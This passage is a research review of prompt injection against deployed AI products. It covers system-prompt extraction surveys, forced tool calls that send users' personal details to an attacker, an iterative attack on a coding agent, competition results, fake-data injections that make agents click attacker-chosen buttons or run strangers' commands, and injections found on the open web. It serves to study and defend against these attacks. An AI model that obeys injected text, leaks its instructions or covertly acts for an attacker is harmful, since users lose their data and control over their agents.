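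Another limitation is that the 50 applications in the trial had public prompts, while an attacker would want hidden ones. Hui and colleagues report that PLeak performs equally well on both, but they checked this on an application of their own. Developers who hide a prompt may also be more likely to tell the model not to reveal it, which would make their applications harder targets than those in the trial.

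The trial also probably took place in 2023, on models that have long since had successors. Hui and colleagues told Poe about the leaks in December 2023 and were still waiting for a reply when they published in May 2024.

### LeChat and ChatGLM

Fu and colleagues tested forced tool calls on LeChat and on ChatGLM, a Chinese chat product. They needed products that loaded external web addresses and whose developers had released an open model from the same family, and only these two qualified. Meta's chat product, for example, did not qualify because it removed every web address from the model's output. The results therefore show what an attacker can do to a suitable target, and a random selection of chat products would presumably have given lower success rates.

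Fu and colleagues tested image-link strings from their laboratory work on the websites, using software to type in the conversations and collect the replies. A daily limit of about 35 conversations meant they could run each test only once.

The first trial used 98 ordinary conversations. On LeChat, the string optimised on Mistral-Nemo triggered a valid call in 85% of them, and 70% of the words it sent out came from the conversation. On ChatGLM, the string optimised on GLM-4 triggered a valid call in 99%, and 63% of the words sent out came from the conversation. Both strings had produced valid calls about 90% of the time on the open models. They lost little effectiveness in transfer, far less than the adapted GCG queries lost on Poe, probably because each open model was closely related to its target, while on Poe the attacker was guessing at the target model.

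In most of the failures, the model listed keywords from the conversation as plain text. Occasionally it wrote the correct link inside a code block, where the browser wouldn't load it. In both cases the model was following the attacker's instructions but got the format wrong. Suffix push is important for jailbreaks, but it probably would have helped little here because the model wasn't refusing.

A second trial reused the 25 job and visa conversations from the laboratory tests, which average 7.4 personal details each. Fu and colleagues also tried a handwritten prompt this time. They calculated precision and the share of details sent using only the runs with a valid call.

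| Product and prompt | Valid calls | Precision | Share of personal details sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, optimised | 100% | 70% | 41% |
| LeChat, handwritten | 44% | 80% | 48% |
| ChatGLM, first optimised string | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM, second optimised string | 92% | 35% | 63% |
| ChatGLM, handwritten | 40% | 89% | 48% |

Fu and colleagues summarise the LeChat attack as having a success rate of nearly 80% in one place and 80% precision in another. Their detailed results give a precision of 79.8% on the open Mistral-Nemo model and 70.4% on LeChat itself, so the lower figure applies to the live product. Precision here is the proportion of terms in the stolen text that were personal details, not the share of attacks that worked or the share of the victim's data that the attacker obtained. Useful extra information, such as the fact that the person was applying for a visa, lowers the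 score.

An attacker would care more about how many details arrive. The optimised string made LeChat send 41% of them, or about three per conversation. The handwritten prompt made it send about 21%, after allowing for the runs in which it triggered no call. On ChatGLM, the figures were about 58% for the second optimised string and 19% for the handwritten prompt. Optimisation roughly doubled the number of details sent on LeChat and tripled it on ChatGLM, although these estimates rest on one run through 25 conversations.

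The first string triggered a tool call in 24 of 25 ChatGLM conversations but leaked no personal details, because the calls only ever sent a term from the attacker's own prompt. The same string had extracted some personal details from the open GLM-4 model. The second string extracted far more on ChatGLM than it had in laboratory tests. Fu and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM runs a larger and substantially different model from the open one. An attacker with access only to the open model could not know which string would work on the product without trying them there.

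Fu and colleagues reported the attack to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and, on 13 September, stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside addresses. The researchers confirmed that this worked. The model was unchanged and would presumably still have written the link, but the user's browser no longer requested the address. The fix stopped handwritten versions of the attack for the same reason, and a better string alone would not have got round it. The drawback was that users could no longer see external images. ChatGLM's developers were harder to reach and had only begun work on a fix when the paper was published.

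### Readable attacks on Claude Code

Later work on agents often optimises readable text. In *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites an injected instruction based on how the target agent reacted. The search starts with disguises based on entries to a public attack competition. After each attempt, a program labels it successful, partially successful, detected or ignored, and describes what happened. The rewriting model receives this description and the full record of earlier attempts. The attacker doesn't need the weights of the agent's model, but does need to see what the agent does, which in practice means running a copy of it.

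On AgentDojo, this raised the success rate on all four models that Chen and colleagues tested. The rise was smallest on GLM-5.1, from 11.6% to 17.5%, and largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 32.9% to 47.8%. AgentVigil, an earlier method with less detailed feedback, did slightly better on GLM-5.1 and worse on the other three.

Chen and colleagues also examined why some injections succeed, using 90 attacks on Qwen3.5-27B. Yang and colleagues had linked prompt leaks to the attention a model gives the attacker's text, but couldn't show that attention caused them. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the attention without changing the text. When they blocked attention to the injected text in a group of middle-to-late layers, 9 of 28 successful attacks changed outcome, compared with 4 when they blocked it in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. When they strengthened attention in the middle-to-late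 layers, up to 15 of 32 failed attacks changed outcome.

This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, at least for one model and readable attacks. But the difference between 9 and 4 could easily be chance, and most of the successful attacks still worked despite the blocking. Attention in those layers seems to be one of several factors.

The test closest to a live product targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Chen and colleagues set nine goals at three levels of severity. The mildest were information leaks, such as reading a sensitive file. Next were single actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, and the most serious were lasting changes to files.

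The plain instruction achieved one of the nine goals. The full method achieved five: all three information leaks and two of the three single actions. It didn't fully achieve any of the three lasting changes, but made partial progress towards each. The disguises and the rewriting each achieved two goals on their own, so most of the gain came from combining them.

The test ran Anthropic's Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.1, another company's model, so the result does not show how a Claude model would have responded. The test also ran in a sandbox that approved the agent's actions automatically, whereas a user might have refused some of them.

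Chen and colleagues suggest that permission boundaries explain why the attack could contact a website but not run a local command. That explanation is hard to accept when approval was automatic, and the model may instead have been more likely to treat the command as suspicious. They also scored each goal by its best result across all attempts, so five out of nine is how many goals an attacker can eventually reach with feedback and repeated tries. The risk could be much lower for a victim who encounters one of these texts once.

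## Surveys of prompt leakage in deployed applications

Hui and colleagues' trial on Poe covered 50 applications, all with public prompts. Researchers have since attacked far more applications whose prompts were hidden, using plain-language queries instead of optimised strings. Yang and colleagues' June 2026 survey, which covers the widest range of platforms, found that 1,064 of 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked.

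### 1,200 applications on six platforms

Yang and colleagues sampled 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. Within each platform, they chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. On the GPT Store and Poe, an application is mostly a system prompt on top of a model. The other four platforms also let developers add tools and workflows.

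The researchers collected attack queries that security communities had published online and used an automated program to send each query ten times. Because the real prompts were hidden, they asked developers who had given contact details whether a reply contained the prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the suspected prompt appeared, with consistent meaning, in at least seven of the ten replies to the same query. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and both had to agree.

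The leak rate ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another. With 200 applications per platform, the 95% confidence intervals are about 75% to 86% and 89% to 96%, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The difference could come from the models, the platforms' own filters or the kinds of application they host, but Yang and colleagues anonymised the platforms in their results, so readers can't easily check these explanations.

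### What consistent answers can prove

Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers but don't report how many of the 1,064 leaks the developers confirmed. If each developer had one application, the only evidence for at least 696 of the leaks is consistent replies and the reviewers' judgement.

The consistency rule is meant to exclude prompts that the model has made up. How well it does this depends on how often made-up prompts agree with each other:

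$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{invented} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{invented})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{invented})}$$

Suppose a reply that looks like a system prompt is equally likely to be real or invented before testing, and real prompts always pass the test. If invented prompts pass 1% of the time, a reply that passes has a 99% chance of being real. If they pass half the time, the chance is 67%.

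Invented prompts might pass quite often, because all ten replies come from the same model answering the same query, and it could invent the same prompt each time. With no information except that it is a travel planner, the model will probably produce similar travel-planning instructions in every reply, and the rule requires only similar meaning. A long reply that repeats odd details word for word is much harder to explain as invention, and the reviewers could take this into account. Running the same queries on applications with known prompts, or with none, would help measure the error rate, but Yang and colleagues describe no such check.

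The rule can also miss real leaks. If a query reveals the prompt half the time, it has only a 17% chance of doing so in at least seven of ten replies, although an attacker who sent it ten times would almost certainly see the prompt at least once. Using several queries gives an application more chances to reach the threshold, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many they used. They also set no minimum for how much of the prompt a reply had to contain. These uncertainties make the 88.7% figure less reliable than the finding that most of the applications leaked.

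The survey sampled 200 applications from each of six platforms, regardless of platform size, so the overall rate is an average over the platforms, not the rate for a typical application. It also covered only applications published on those platforms. Companies that run their own assistants can add software that checks each reply before the user sees it, so those assistants might leak less often.

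### Defensive instructions and leaked contents

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had one, so the instructions' exact failure rate is unknown. But even if all 136 did, about 553 of 689 applications with the instruction leaked, or 80%, so the instructions protected at most a fifth of the applications that used them. Yang and colleagues used their attention analysis to try to explain these failures.

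The table shows what the leaked prompts contained. One prompt can appear in several rows, and the approximate numbers follow from the published percentages.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The application's tasks and rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge base content, such as private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
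| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

The access secrets include private service addresses and system identifiers as well as keys, so fewer than 17 applications may have exposed a key that a stranger could use. The personal details include phone numbers and home addresses, which the applications have no obvious need for. Some developers removed such details after Yang and colleagues contacted them.

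For most of these applications, the leak exposed the developer's work but no passwords or private files. The workflow details would be more useful to someone planning a forced tool call.

### Ten thousand custom GPTs

Wei, Xue and colleagues reported an even higher rate in 2025 for a single platform. They divided a list of 100,000 custom GPTs into three groups by number of conversations and randomly sampled 10,000. The GPTs were live products, and the attacks were again in plain language.

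The researchers first asked openly for the instructions, which worked on 9,515 GPTs. When that failed, they disguised the request as another task. Standard disguises worked on a further 161 GPTs, and disguises refined by hand worked on 217 more. The total is 9,893 of 10,000 GPTs, slightly more than the 98.8% that the paper reports. For the remaining 107, they used longer conversations to get the GPT to help write instructions for a similar product. They judged 54 of these reconstructions successful, but a reconstruction only imitates the original instructions and may share little of their wording.

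Wei and colleagues first checked whether a reply contained the standard sentence that OpenAI puts at the start of every GPT's instructions. A match is weak evidence of a leak, because some of the queries quoted the beginning of that sentence and a model could have made up the rest.

They then attacked 500 of the GPTs three times each, using a different query each time. For about 80% of these GPTs, the extracted texts were more than 90% similar on most measures. Agreement across different queries is better evidence that the texts are genuine than agreement across repeats of one query, because rewording the query is likely to change a made-up answer. Many of the lower scores occurred because some replies also included OpenAI's default instructions.

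Wei and colleagues tested the instructions they had extracted with hand-refined queries by building copies of 50 of those GPTs and asking each copy and its original the same questions. Their answers had an average semantic similarity of 0.814, compared with 0.825 for two answers from the same original, so the copies behaved almost exactly like the originals. However, the copies also had the originals' names and descriptions, and the test did not include copies with only those to show how much the extracted instructions contributed.

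Wei and colleagues also counted 2,157 GPTs with defensive instructions, which gives a rough idea of how much such instructions help. Open requests worked on 77.5% of these GPTs, and disguised requests raised the total to 95%. The counts imply that open requests worked on every GPT without defensive instructions. Longer defences tended to be more effective, especially those with examples of attacks and a fixed refusal.

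This comparison is flawed because the 2,157 include about 50 GPTs that never revealed their instructions, so Wei and colleagues can only have inferred that these had a defence. Some GPTs also left out the defensive sentences when they recited the rest of their instructions, so a protected GPT could look unprotected. The same omission could have lowered the 52% in Yang and colleagues' survey.

### Forty-one models and no known prompt

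Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a 100% success rate in *Just Ask*, for 41 models tested in January 2026. Their main test used models rather than finished applications, and accessed them through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface.

Their attacker, JustAsk, is a coding agent with 28 tactics that people wrote in advance. Half of the tactics are single messages and half are patterns for longer conversations. The agent learns which tactics suit a particular target by choosing the one with the highest score:

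$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_s$ is tactic $s$'s success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $N$ is the total number of attempts and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours tactics the agent has hardly used, so a bad first result doesn't rule a tactic out permanently. In practice the agent rarely needed much help from this formula, because 33 of the 41 models responded to a single request.

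Zheng and colleagues converted the replies into vectors that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the replies were when the agent repeated a tactic and when it changed tactics. They counted an extraction as successful if the average similarity was 0.7 or more. They acknowledge that this measures agreement between replies rather than accuracy when the actual prompt is unknown.

Only one model, Grok, returned what looked like its prompt text. Twelve others gave detailed rules, and the remaining 28 gave only a basic identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong company as their developer. Programmers who use a model through an API normally supply the system prompt themselves, so some of these models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. A model can learn in training to describe itself as helpful and harmless, and would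 then do so consistently without copying a prompt. The 100% figure shows that every model described itself fairly consistently, which is a much weaker result than 41 leaked prompts.

The method looks better where the real text was available for comparison. The prompt extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the version published by its developer, xAI. Claude Code, a finished product, returned its own prompt of almost 7,000 tokens when asked directly. The prompt extracted from one of its subordinate agents had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered from the program's files.

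In tests with known prompts, consistency also correlated with accuracy (0.94). But all of those tests included a real prompt, so they can't show how the score behaves when there is no prompt to extract.

Zheng and colleagues also used known prompts to test defensive instructions on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average similarity between the extracted and real text from 0.72 to 0.68, and a long instruction describing the known attacks reduced it to 0.59.

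### A secret that no model could guess

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, by Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), describes a study called Nevan, which also tested 363 models through OpenRouter. The researchers avoided the problem of made-up prompts by writing the system prompt themselves. The prompt contained a random 16-character code of letters and digits and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to get each model to output the code.

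Software checked each reply for the exact code. There are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ possible codes, so a model couldn't have guessed the right one. The software also hid the code from the attacking agent, which otherwise might have included it in a later query.

The code leaked from 296 of the 363 models on the list (82%). The rate is 86% without the 17 models that were unavailable or unsuitable for a text test. The other 50 models never leaked the code.

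These rates reflect sustained effort. A model that resisted one technique stayed in the queue for the next, and at one stage the agent worked alone for about five and a half hours and obtained the code from 59 more models. An attack counted as a success if at least one conversation worked, even if most attempts would fail. More than half of the successful attacks involved a language other than English, but this doesn't show that such attacks work best, because the researchers tried a translation technique first, when all the models that were easy to attack were still in the queue.

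Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that the code had no stated purpose, and that a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. The test also involved no tools, retrieved documents or output filter. Their exact check makes the result much more certain than the one from *Just Ask*, but the result applies to a short secret in a bare model, not to the full prompt of a working product.

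### An assistant that kept its prompt

A product can reveal a good deal about how it works without leaking its system prompt. The security company Quarkslab found this when it tested a customer's support assistant before launch. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) reports that the team made more than 200 attempts and never obtained the prompt.

The first 129 attempts asked the assistant about itself in some way, and all failed. The team then stopped asking about the assistant and instead specified the format of its answer. The second attempt of this kind, number 131 overall, produced a leak. Later attempts revealed the assistant's tool calls with their arguments, the output of its safety classifier, and the internal documents it had retrieved, including procedures written for support staff.

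El Yadini demonstrates the attack on an imitation of the assistant, built for an invented health insurer. A user asks about an insurance claim and gets an ordinary answer in prose. When the user asks for the same answer as raw data, the reply contains the tool's full output. The system prompt tells the model to refuse questions about itself, but this doesn't cover questions about a claim. The server passes the model's output to the user unchanged.

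El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. Giving the model less data would also help, since it can't reveal a document or field that it never receives. The imitation shows how the attack works but not how often it would succeed, and the original case was a single product that had not yet launched.

This assistant would have counted as secure in a survey that tested only for system prompt leaks, but an attacker would learn from its tool calls which functions to target and what arguments they take. This information is similar to the workflow details that Yang and colleagues found in 5.1% of leaking applications. Some of the 136 applications in their survey that did not leak their prompts could have similar leaks.

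### What optimisation adds

If applications like those in Yang and colleagues' survey already leak 88.7% of the time to publicly available queries, optimised strings could raise the rate by at most 11.3 percentage points. They would be most useful against the applications that resisted every other attack. None of these studies tried optimised strings on the targets that had resisted plain-language queries, so nobody knows how many would have leaked.

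Zheng and colleagues directly compared PLeak's optimised queries with handwritten ones from the Raccoon catalogue, and tested JustAsk alongside them. In the table, the four models had a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, and each attack had three attempts. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are coding assistants whose prompts are public, and JustAsk had 15 attempts on each. The scores measure how close in meaning the best extracted text was to the real prompt, with a maximum of 1.

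| Target | PLeak (optimised) | Raccoon (handwritten) | JustAsk (chosen tactics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The handwritten queries beat the optimised ones on every target. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request scored 0.80, higher than any of the three attacks. On Poe, by contrast, PLeak did far better than handwritten queries.

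The likely reason is that PLeak's queries transferred poorly to these models. A readable request depends only on the model understanding it, and newer models are better at that. The test doesn't show what an optimised string could do if the attacker had the target's weights or could run the search on the target. The scores also measure similarity of meaning, so they could hide an advantage in recovering the exact words. Zheng and colleagues were also evaluating their own method, although the main comparison here is between two of its rivals.

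Choosing among readable tactics helped when the agent had more attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, JustAsk improved from 0.76 with three attempts to 0.89 with ten, while the plain request stayed at 0.80. JustAsk is also a form of optimisation, but it searches over human-readable tactics and doesn't need a gradient.

An attacker who wants to copy a typical published application therefore has little reason to start with token-level search, because a public collection of handwritten queries is freely available.

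### Why the Poe results are not comparable

Comparing these surveys with the 2024 results on Poe could be misleading. In Hui and colleagues' trial on Poe, the best set of handwritten queries recovered the complete prompt from 24% of applications and PLeak from 72%. Poe was also one of the six platforms Yang and colleagues surveyed, all of which had leak rates of at least 81%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that plain-language attacks have more than tripled their success on Poe and overtaken optimised strings.

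But the two studies measured different things. Hui and colleagues knew the real prompts and counted only complete copies as leaks. Yang and colleagues, who didn't know the real prompts, accepted replies with a consistent meaning and left the final decision to reviewers. The number of attempts also differed, with Hui and colleagues using four PLeak queries and Yang and colleagues sending every query in their collection ten times.

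The targets also differed. The applications in Hui and colleagues' trial had public prompts, which probably made them easier to attack. The models behind Poe's applications have also changed since then, and newer models may be better at refusing a request for the prompt or at carrying it out. With so many differences, the change in the rate can't be attributed to the attacks.

A fair comparison would use both kinds of query equally often on the same applications, all with known prompts. Zheng and colleagues' test on Gemini CLI and Codex CLI comes closest, but it covers only those two products.

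## How often injected text triggers tool calls in current products

There seems to be no survey of forced tool calls across thousands of live applications, as researchers can do for system prompt leaks. This may be because asking for a system prompt harms nobody, while making an application delete files or send money would do real damage. The evidence comes instead from competitions with simulated agents, demonstrations on a handful of products, and scans of the web for existing injections. Almost all of it concerns readable text, not optimised strings.

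### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions that pay people to make models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Claude models were the most resistant, but every model eventually failed in every scenario.

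Some scenarios only required the model to write something prohibited, while others required a tool call, such as opening another patient's medical records. For prohibited actions, the average success rate was 36.8% when attackers planted text in material the agent read and 4.2% when they typed to the agent directly. Participants could choose either route, so the two groups of attempts may differ in other ways. Still, the large gap suggests that these agents resisted direct requests from users better than instructions planted in documents.

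A second competition, in late 2025, dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The scenarios resembled ordinary office and programming work. In one, the injected text had to make an email-sorting agent mark a warning about a contract deadline as read. In another, it had to make a coding agent add a backdoor to a program it was repairing.

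In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program looked for the harmful tool call, and a language model then scored whether the agent's final message to the user revealed the attack. If it did, the attempt failed. The second check matters because people rarely read the long log of an agent's actions.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better, but across all 13 models there was no statistically significant link between resistance and scores on a difficult science test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, yet attacks worked almost twice as often on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents calling ordinary tools, 3.1% against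 agents operating a screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

The most successful strategies all used readable text. They included inventing a line of reasoning for the agent, telling it to skip its safety checks, and promising rewards or threatening punishment. The best of them worked in only 4.3% of attempts, not much above the average, so the choice of strategy probably mattered less than how well the text fitted the scenario.

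Participants in the competition had little opportunity to use optimised strings. Gray Swan hid the models' names, so participants couldn't tell which open model to run a search on, and the closed models returned only their replies. The results therefore don't show how well such strings would have worked.

### Why the average attempt is a poor guide

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's single-turn vulnerability, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. A real attacker would usually know less. But the rates are averages that include beginners' attempts and first drafts, whereas a real attacker can practise in private and send only the version that works best.

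Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Optimised strings have followed a similar pattern so far. Strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised on a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude, and Ball and colleagues found that strings transferred better from the more resistant of their two models. With both kinds of attack, text that works on a resistant model seems to exploit a weakness that other models share.

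A few readable templates were especially versatile. One participant's template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Although developed without gradients, it is about as useful to a third-party attacker as the universal strings that laboratory searches try to find.

Participants kept finding new successes against each model at a fairly steady rate, with no sign of running out of ideas. But the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts and failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been evenly spread and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, it would have failed in about 30. As on Poe, a target that has withstood many attempts is more likely than average to withstand the next.

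### Four rates for the same model

The competition also shows how much a published rate depends on what the testers count. The table scores the same two models in four ways. The second row is partly an estimate, calculated from the share of triggered actions that also passed the check on the agent's final message.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered the action and hid it | 0.5% | 8.5% |
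| Attempts that triggered the action, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Saved attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |

The second row comes closest to measuring how often injected text triggers a tool call, but it may still understate the rate. The judges scored only the attempts that participants submitted, and participants had little reason to submit one in which the agent told the user what it had done. Each agent also had only one turn, so one that stopped to ask the user a question counted as having resisted, although in a real product the user might then have said yes.

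The two competitions are even harder to compare. The drop in overall success rate from 12.7% in the 2025 competition to 3.2% in the later one isn't clear evidence of progress, because the first figure is a share of sessions, and participants could presumably send several messages in a session. Dividing the 2025 competition's 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. The similarity between 3.4% and 3.2% doesn't show a lack of progress either, because the 2025 competition included direct attacks and didn't require the agent to hide what it had done.

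The number of attempts matters just as much. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks in the 2025 competition and ran it on 19 models. With one query per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries per scenario, most models broke them in close to 100%.

The rerun of saved attacks is better evidence of progress. Of the 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because some of the attacks came from people who had been attacking it, but at most 369 did. Even if all 369 worked on it again, about 36% of the rest also worked, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

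### Developers' tests

Developers publish prompt injection test results in the reports that accompany new models. They choose how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker is a person or a program, and whether the product's other safeguards are on. Two developers' percentages are comparable only if those choices match and both count the same thing as a success.

Many of these tests involve an outside tester. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, covers two tests from Gray Swan. One is a later edition of the injection competition. The other uses Shade, an automated attacker that frontier developers have also used in their evaluations, according to Dziemian and colleagues. An outside tester makes the results more credible, though not fully independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the 2025 competition, and employees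 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the second competition. The UK and US governments' AI institutes took part in both competitions.

Gray Swan also shares successful attacks with the developers of the affected models. This helps developers repair their models, but a model trained on those attacks might still be vulnerable to new ones. Repeating the competition with new scenarios is a sensible way to address this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan had run further rounds up to August 2026.

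Google doesn't expect models to become immune to prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on."

The competitions also tested models in simulated settings rather than in complete products. Reflection's report describes a newer contest, a three-week bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, which should be closer to testing real products. A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools, keeps its records and asks the user for permission.

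### False data instead of false instructions

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attacked released products with text that contains no obvious instruction to the agent. Agent data injection leaves the user's request unchanged and gives the agent false information about the world, whereas an ordinary injection tells the agent to do something the user didn't ask for.

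An email tool returns a sender and a body for each message. The mail service fills in the sender, so an agent can reasonably trust it, but anybody can write anything in the body. If the body contains text that looks like the start of another message from somebody the user trusts, the model may treat that text as a second email.

Choi and colleagues write the difference as follows. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the data that outsiders can write, and $D_A$ the attacker's addition to it, with $\|$ for joining text. In an ordinary injection,

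$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

so the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions. In agent data injection,

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

and the model behaves as if the text had been part of its trusted data. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would stop the first attack but could still fall for the second.

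Older attacks such as SQL injection also rely on text that imitates structure, but the imitation must be exact because a conventional parser rejects anything else. Choi and colleagues found that language models often accepted imitations that a parser would have treated as plain text. This makes the attack easy to write by hand, without searching for an optimised string.

Researchers demonstrated the attack on three products that browse the web: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. A product review contained text that looked like part of the agent's own description of the page. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to click a harmless button to read more but instead clicked one the attacker had chosen, which could be a purchase button.

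Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, were also vulnerable. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and the agent ran a command from a stranger whose comment appeared to come from the maintainer. In another, the agent approved a malicious code change because its description contained what looked like a record of the agent's own earlier review.

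All three coding agents asked for the user's approval before acting, as they do by default. This didn't help much because the agents repeated the same false information in their requests, and a user who reads that the maintainer recommended a command will probably allow it. Claude in Chrome also asked, but didn't identify the element it was about to click. Requiring approval would have blocked the Windsurf attacks, where the agent contacted an unfamiliar website that the user had given it no reason to visit, but it is weaker when the action looks like what the user requested.

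The browsing attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which labels page elements with random codes. The other products numbered the elements in order, so an attacker could guess the number of the right button.

These demonstrations show that agent data injection can work on real products, but they don't measure how often it would succeed. In separate tests on six models, it succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time with one common data format and 33.3% to 100% of the time with descriptions of web pages. Against agents with some of the best defences, ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, and agent data injection up to 50%. The tests assume that the attacker knows how the product formats its data, and Choi and colleagues say attackers can find this out in practice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared.

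A low rate for ordinary injections, whether from a competition or a developer, may therefore say little about this kind of attack.

### Injections on the open web

Scans of the web show which attacks people have planted outside a laboratory. The largest with published counts, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two other search services raised the total to 15,387.

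Few of the injections in Common Crawl were attempts at theft. About 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Site owners had written about four-fifths of the injections. Most of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. The most common template was an instruction to output random numbers, and the next most common was a request for a story.

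Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, for pages reduced to plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Closed models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, the output flagged the injection but still followed it.

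The low average is partly misleading because some models failed to process long pages at all, and those failures don't count as compliance. The test also didn't involve tools, so it showed whether models followed injected instructions, such as switching to German, but not whether they would send anyone's data elsewhere.

Google scanned several monthly versions of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that most injections were pranks, advice to AI systems, self-promotion or attempts to keep bots away. It found a small number aimed at stealing data and some that told agents to delete files, but these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no underlying counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

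The same month, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, published a more alarming account, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It describes text on live websites with instructions for agents to hand over a secret key, delete files, visit an administrator's page, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon. The payloads are real, but he reports no case of an agent obeying one. Some also hardly look criminal, such as a request for a poem about corn and another for the word "cows" in the summary.

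Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases, including the same PayPal website. Its most serious example is a scam advertisement with 24 hidden injections, all meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. This looks like a real attempt to make money, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

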